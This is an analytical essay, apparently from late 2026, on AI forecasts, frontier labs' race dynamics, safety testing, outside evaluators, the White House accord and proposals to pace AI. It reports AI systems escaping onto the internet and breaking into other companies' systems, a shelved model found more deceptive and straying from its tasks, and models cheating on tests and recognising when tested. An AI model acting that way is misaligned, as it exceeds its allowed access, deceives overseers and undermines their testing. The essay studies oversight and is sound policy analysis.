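If METR's central estimate is right, the group's earlier model failed badly, scoring at least 0.92 on that question. The group wasn't sure why, which is a reason to be careful with the replacement model. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a more specific objection. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but not whether an AI that excelled at this research would soon master every other field, which may require data that takes time to collect. This objection applies more strongly to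 the forecast for all expert work than to the one for AI research. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's speed-up.

Other forecasters also moved their dates that month. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030. Many of these forecasters were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

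### What lab leaders said would happen

Todd found that things company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18. Eighteen months is three times as long as expected, and the same proportional error would make a three-year forecast six years late. Whether such a forecast counts as a miss depends on how strictly the judge treats its date. AI Forecast Ledger, which holds people to their dates, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted only the one about an Olympiad gold medal as correct. It aims to record the most prominent predictions, which may not be typical.

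Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". This forecast is listed in the ledger as a miss. "Probably" means more than 50 per cent, so his Brier score for this forecast is worse than 0.25, whatever exact probability he had in mind.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Seven months later this wasn't true even at Anthropic, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) argues, so the forecast missed its date. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Amodei had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within 12 months, but that claim is too weak to score because he said only that it "might" happen.

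Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. The word "may" means the forecast can't strictly be wrong, but the ledger marks it as a miss. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it four out of ten, because companies started using agents but saw little change in their output.

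Altman did better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Altman did not define a novel insight, but that result would meet almost any definition. If "likely" meant 75 per cent, he scored 0.06.

Anthropic made a more precise forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes its definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Anthropic gave a date and a fairly clear test, but no probability. The Redwood article gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance, which will earn a Brier score of 0.88 if the forecast comes true and 0.004 if it doesn't. The deadline hasn't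 passed. AI has produced mathematics at the level Anthropic describes, but the definition also requires that level in most other fields.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out plans for an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Sam Altman called these internal goals and said OpenAI "may totally fail", so they were targets rather than forecasts.

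OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the intern goal, and gave more detailed evidence in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

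This is real progress, and human interns also fail at many of their tasks. But OpenAI had not set a pass mark in advance, and it judged the result itself. Its researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. If they had learned which tasks suited the agents, the success rate would rise even without better agents, while a shift to harder tasks would make the figures understate the improvement. An outside evaluator could avoid this problem by giving each new model the same set of tasks.

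The 2028 goal is even harder to judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman describing the goal as to have "a true automated AI researcher and define what that means". The statement "We aim to have it by March 2028" lacks the definition and the probability needed to score it.

One way to score a forecast is to use a test with a clear yes-or-no result. For example, an outside body could choose 50 research projects that would each take a skilled person a month, give them to an AI in March 2028, and ask experts to compare its results with people's without knowing which are which. The AI would pass if the experts judged at least 40 of its results to be as good as the human ones.

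Scoring the forecast also requires a probability. If OpenAI gave itself an 80 per cent chance of passing, it would score 0.04 for success and 0.64 for failure. If it gave 50 per cent, it would score 0.25 either way, and failure would not be very embarrassing. Without a probability, OpenAI can call success proof of its foresight and excuse failure by saying the goal was ambitious.

### Better AI and slower effects

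Forecasts of AI's capabilities should be scored separately from forecasts of its effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, but many had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

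A large gain in coding speed could lead to a small gain in releases because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release, a figure invented for illustration, and the rest is deciding what to build, checking it and fixing what users complain about. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77 per cent of what it was, so the team can release about 30 per cent more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56 per cent more. Some of the extra coding may also not have been worth releasing.

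Some effects came sooner than forecasters expected. *AI 2027* was aggressive for its time, but it predicted that the leading AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion. But revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, and they may pay long before they work out how to use it well.

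## The race argument at the frontier AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about a race to build powerful AI when they started, then became leading competitors in it. Each argued that careful developers had to work at the frontier to make the technology safe. By the summer of 2026, the chief scientists of both companies were asking the American government to help make a slowdown possible.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

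In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Being willing to yield to a careful rival removes much of the reason to cut corners. But OpenAI also insisted that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough, so it planned to keep competing hard until such a rival came close.

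In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first, but the promise binds the company only loosely because nobody can tell when it applies. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter has no measurable test for whether a project is careful or close to AGI. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" in less than two years. If OpenAI believed that forecast and considered Anthropic careful, it arguably should have stepped aside then. OpenAI kept competing, and could have justified this by saying that Anthropic gave no probability, that OpenAI was just as close, or that Anthropic was not careful enough.

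In OpenAI's defence, nobody in 2018 could have written a good test for a technology that didn't exist, and even a vague promise gives employees and critics something to hold a company to. A precise promise might also have been illegal. Felstead explains that OpenAI would be acting alone if it stopped competing, but stopping in order to help a rival might be an unlawful agreement between the two companies to restrict output.

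OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that left out the promise (Euronews, 2026). Sam Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody had that power. The charter on OpenAI's website still included the old clause in August, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. The promise was meant to allow more time for safety precautions. Sharing AI widely might keep one company from becoming too powerful, but it doesn't provide that time.

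### Anthropic's race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive explains the company's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a careful company at the frontier can publish safety techniques for others to use, show that responsible practices are affordable, and inform the public about the risks. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from racing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The race to the top works partly through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

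A careful company at the frontier also makes everyone else hurry. Amodei concedes that while the race to the top works better for the leader, being ahead "also accelerates the field". METR estimated that by November 2026 Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

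Amodei answers that other people would build the technology anyway, some of them in authoritarian states, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. There is some evidence that rivals copy its practices. Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own three months later. In October 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI did the same in November. Governments and the public were also pressing for such measures, so these changes can't be credited to Anthropic alone.

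Pressure from job candidates also works only on practices they can see. They can read a published policy, but they can't easily find out how much computing power a safety team gets or whether executives listen to it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Like OpenAI's promise to step aside, this statement includes no test for when it would apply, and the company itself would decide.

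### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its most powerful new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* takes the word "reckless" from a tester who said the company should be more cautious. Some researchers also said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI answered that safety was still a priority and that it used automated tools and tested near-final versions of its models.

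The fall in testing time from months to days probably overstates how much testing has been lost. Automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks, and companies now release models more often, so each model may differ less from the last. But automation mainly speeds up tests that someone has already thought of, and people still need time to find new kinds of danger. Engineers at de Havilland and NASA missed the dangers that mattered because they hadn't thought to test for them.

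In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints from outside testers. Some said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model. Several groups often shared one connection to a model, with a usage cap, so they couldn't finish large tests before the release. Tests were also getting more expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test that would require secret software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier lab told EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, that the model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

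Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said many of these problems arose because companies gave testers access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. The testers had no power to delay a release, whereas the FDA could make vaccine companies wait for two months of safety data in 2020.

Giving testers more time before release would also leave some of the danger unaddressed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Testers would therefore need access while a company is still training the model. Chan adds that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them, problems that more time alone won't fix.

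### Safety teams and the people who left

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never provided that much and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Because the promise was based on the 2023 amount, the team's share would fall to 2 per cent of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold.

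Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead). Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Another safety researcher, who left later, put more of the blame on the race. The researcher wrote that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up".

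In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the escape. If so, the safety staff had noticed a problem but lacked the authority to act on it, much like the engineers who objected before the *Challenger* launch.

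OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and argued that talking to METR was his job. The three feared that how OpenAI had talked about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement.

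Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Companies have secrets to protect, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees nervous about passing bad news to an evaluator. That could do more damage than a smaller budget, because managers may never learn what their staff chose not to report.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. People who resign in protest are a skewed sample, since contented staff rarely write public letters. But several of these critics had been in charge of the work they said was suffering, so they were well placed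 to know.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to have specific safeguards ready before it trained or released models with certain dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Later versions of both policies made more allowance for what rivals did.

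| Version | What the company may do if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a rogue state, after consulting governments |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No provision for rivals |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if a rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones. It would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
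| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not add meaningfully to the overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Carry on training where it had once promised to stop. It would delay if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |

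In Anthropic's first version, only something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe could trigger the exception, but a year later an ordinary competitor could trigger it too. By 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors carried on wouldn't have helped anyone.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a dangerous system is already available, a second one adds little danger. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a terrorist who can get help from one company's unguarded model gains little from another's. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because each company's system could escape separately. If a careful company's system has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and a careless rival's has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one escapes is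 about 6 per cent. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until its own chance is 4 per cent, it is still more protective than its rival, but the combined chance rises to about 9 per cent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would allow this, because the least careful company would set the minimum. Its condition about not adding to the overall risk should prevent it, if the company measures the risk correctly.

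Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Writing mainly about military AI, they argue that its promoters use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards than engineers apply to other dangerous technology, such as nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the study of risk, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people a year. Even during the nuclear arms race, he believed that in a democracy experts should measure risks and let society decide which to accept.

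Starr's limit is 0.01 per cent a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent in a decade averages over 1 per cent a year, more than a hundred times that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West consider such estimates speculative, and Hubinger's is a personal judgement about AI in general, not a measurement of one company's product. Even an estimate fifty times lower would exceed the limit. The companies can fairly reply that no government has set them a limit.

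### Releases and training runs that labs delayed

Labs do not always put the race first. In September 2026, safety tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed the company by weeks rather than years, though rivals could win customers in that time.

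Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was a limited sacrifice because, as Basu notes, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes Amodei's explanation. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that thieves would need to copy a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more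 than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they will probably start the January run with better methods than they had in November and make up most of the lost time.

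Amodei's stated aim, however, was better security and alignment, and how much the delay slows AI is a poor measure of that. If six more weeks of preparation really set progress back by only a few days, they seem well worth it, and other labs could do the same. The delay may do more harm to Anthropic's business, because a later model can lose customers even if the research behind it hardly slows. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the LessWrong post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could matter more than the delay, but the estimate of two to three days doesn't include it.

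Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A short wait for every new model therefore delays automation more than a single longer wait, because each model helps to build the next.

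The two companies have also let in outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators are much better placed than someone with a shared connection and a few days, but neither company has given them the power to stop a release.

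### The call for a common limit

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company said that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

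On 28 July 2026, employees of the labs published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Kaplan, Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

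Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but many signatories of the open letter seem willing to slow down if the others do too, which is closer to a trust dilemma. The letter doesn't prove how their companies would behave. In a trust dilemma, evaluators who can confirm that everyone has slowed down might be most of what the labs need, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties.

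The labs face a legal risk if they agree on a limit among themselves. Felstead explains that American courts could treat a joint pause as an illegal restriction of output, even if its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe. One law gives some protection to companies that do research together, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. In December 2024, regulators also withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Congress could allow temporary agreements tied to specific dangers. Until it does, a lab's lawyers have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

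In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same month, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI was now speeding up its own development and because he feared that agents as badly behaved as those in OpenAI's July incident could cause catastrophic damage once they were more capable. He proposed that labs accept embedded evaluators. He also proposed that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed with their governments' help, and that those governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Axios (December 2026) reports in *AI leaders beg* that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

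In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His reasoning is a version of the argument that safety research needs capable systems. In 2026, the same argument supports slowing down, because researchers now have systems worth studying and need time to study them. Amodei believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

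### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
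2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Gan's model, it would not slow the race, because it has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

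The accord could still do some good, because a board committee that must hear from the safety team makes it harder for executives to ignore a warning or keep it quiet. But the committee is part of the company and shares its interest in releasing products. Checks survived at NASA after the Apollo fire and at the FDA in 2020 partly because the people doing them did not answer to the managers who had to meet the deadline.

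In his November essay Amodei proposed laws that would go further. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier lab. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Labs would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

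### Regulatory capture and the lead over China

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because large labs can afford audits and licensed testers more easily than a new competitor can. A shared limit on the pace of development would also spare each lab the cost of trying to outpace the others, which is one reason such agreements are suspect under antitrust law. But a waiting period for the most capable models would most restrict the companies that make them. It would give smaller firms and developers of freely downloadable models longer to catch up, so it would be a poor way for the leaders to protect themselves.

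Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who supports stricter rules, says that technology companies ask for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI answers that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. A company could sincerely want one national law and still oppose differing state laws. Its support for a particular bill that would bind it is therefore a better test of its sincerity than its support for regulation in general.

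The administration's main objection to a pause was that China would overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". He was placing an almost unlimited value on winning the race, but Pachocki and Hubinger were describing a danger of about the same size in continuing it.

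Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. If China did not slow down, the United States would still lead by one to eight and a half months. It might lose less of its lead than this, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came later. On these figures, Bessent's objection fails against Amodei's waiting period, though only narrowly at the lower end of the range.

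The objection has more force against the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so will require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants to work with China on safety, while keeping limits on chip exports, and welcomes the hotline the White House has set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. But he writes little about an international agreement, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

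Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, the United States could get most of that time from its lead, perhaps helped by China's own delays. If it takes a decade, no domestic law can provide that much time. The shorter estimate is hard to rely on because Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.
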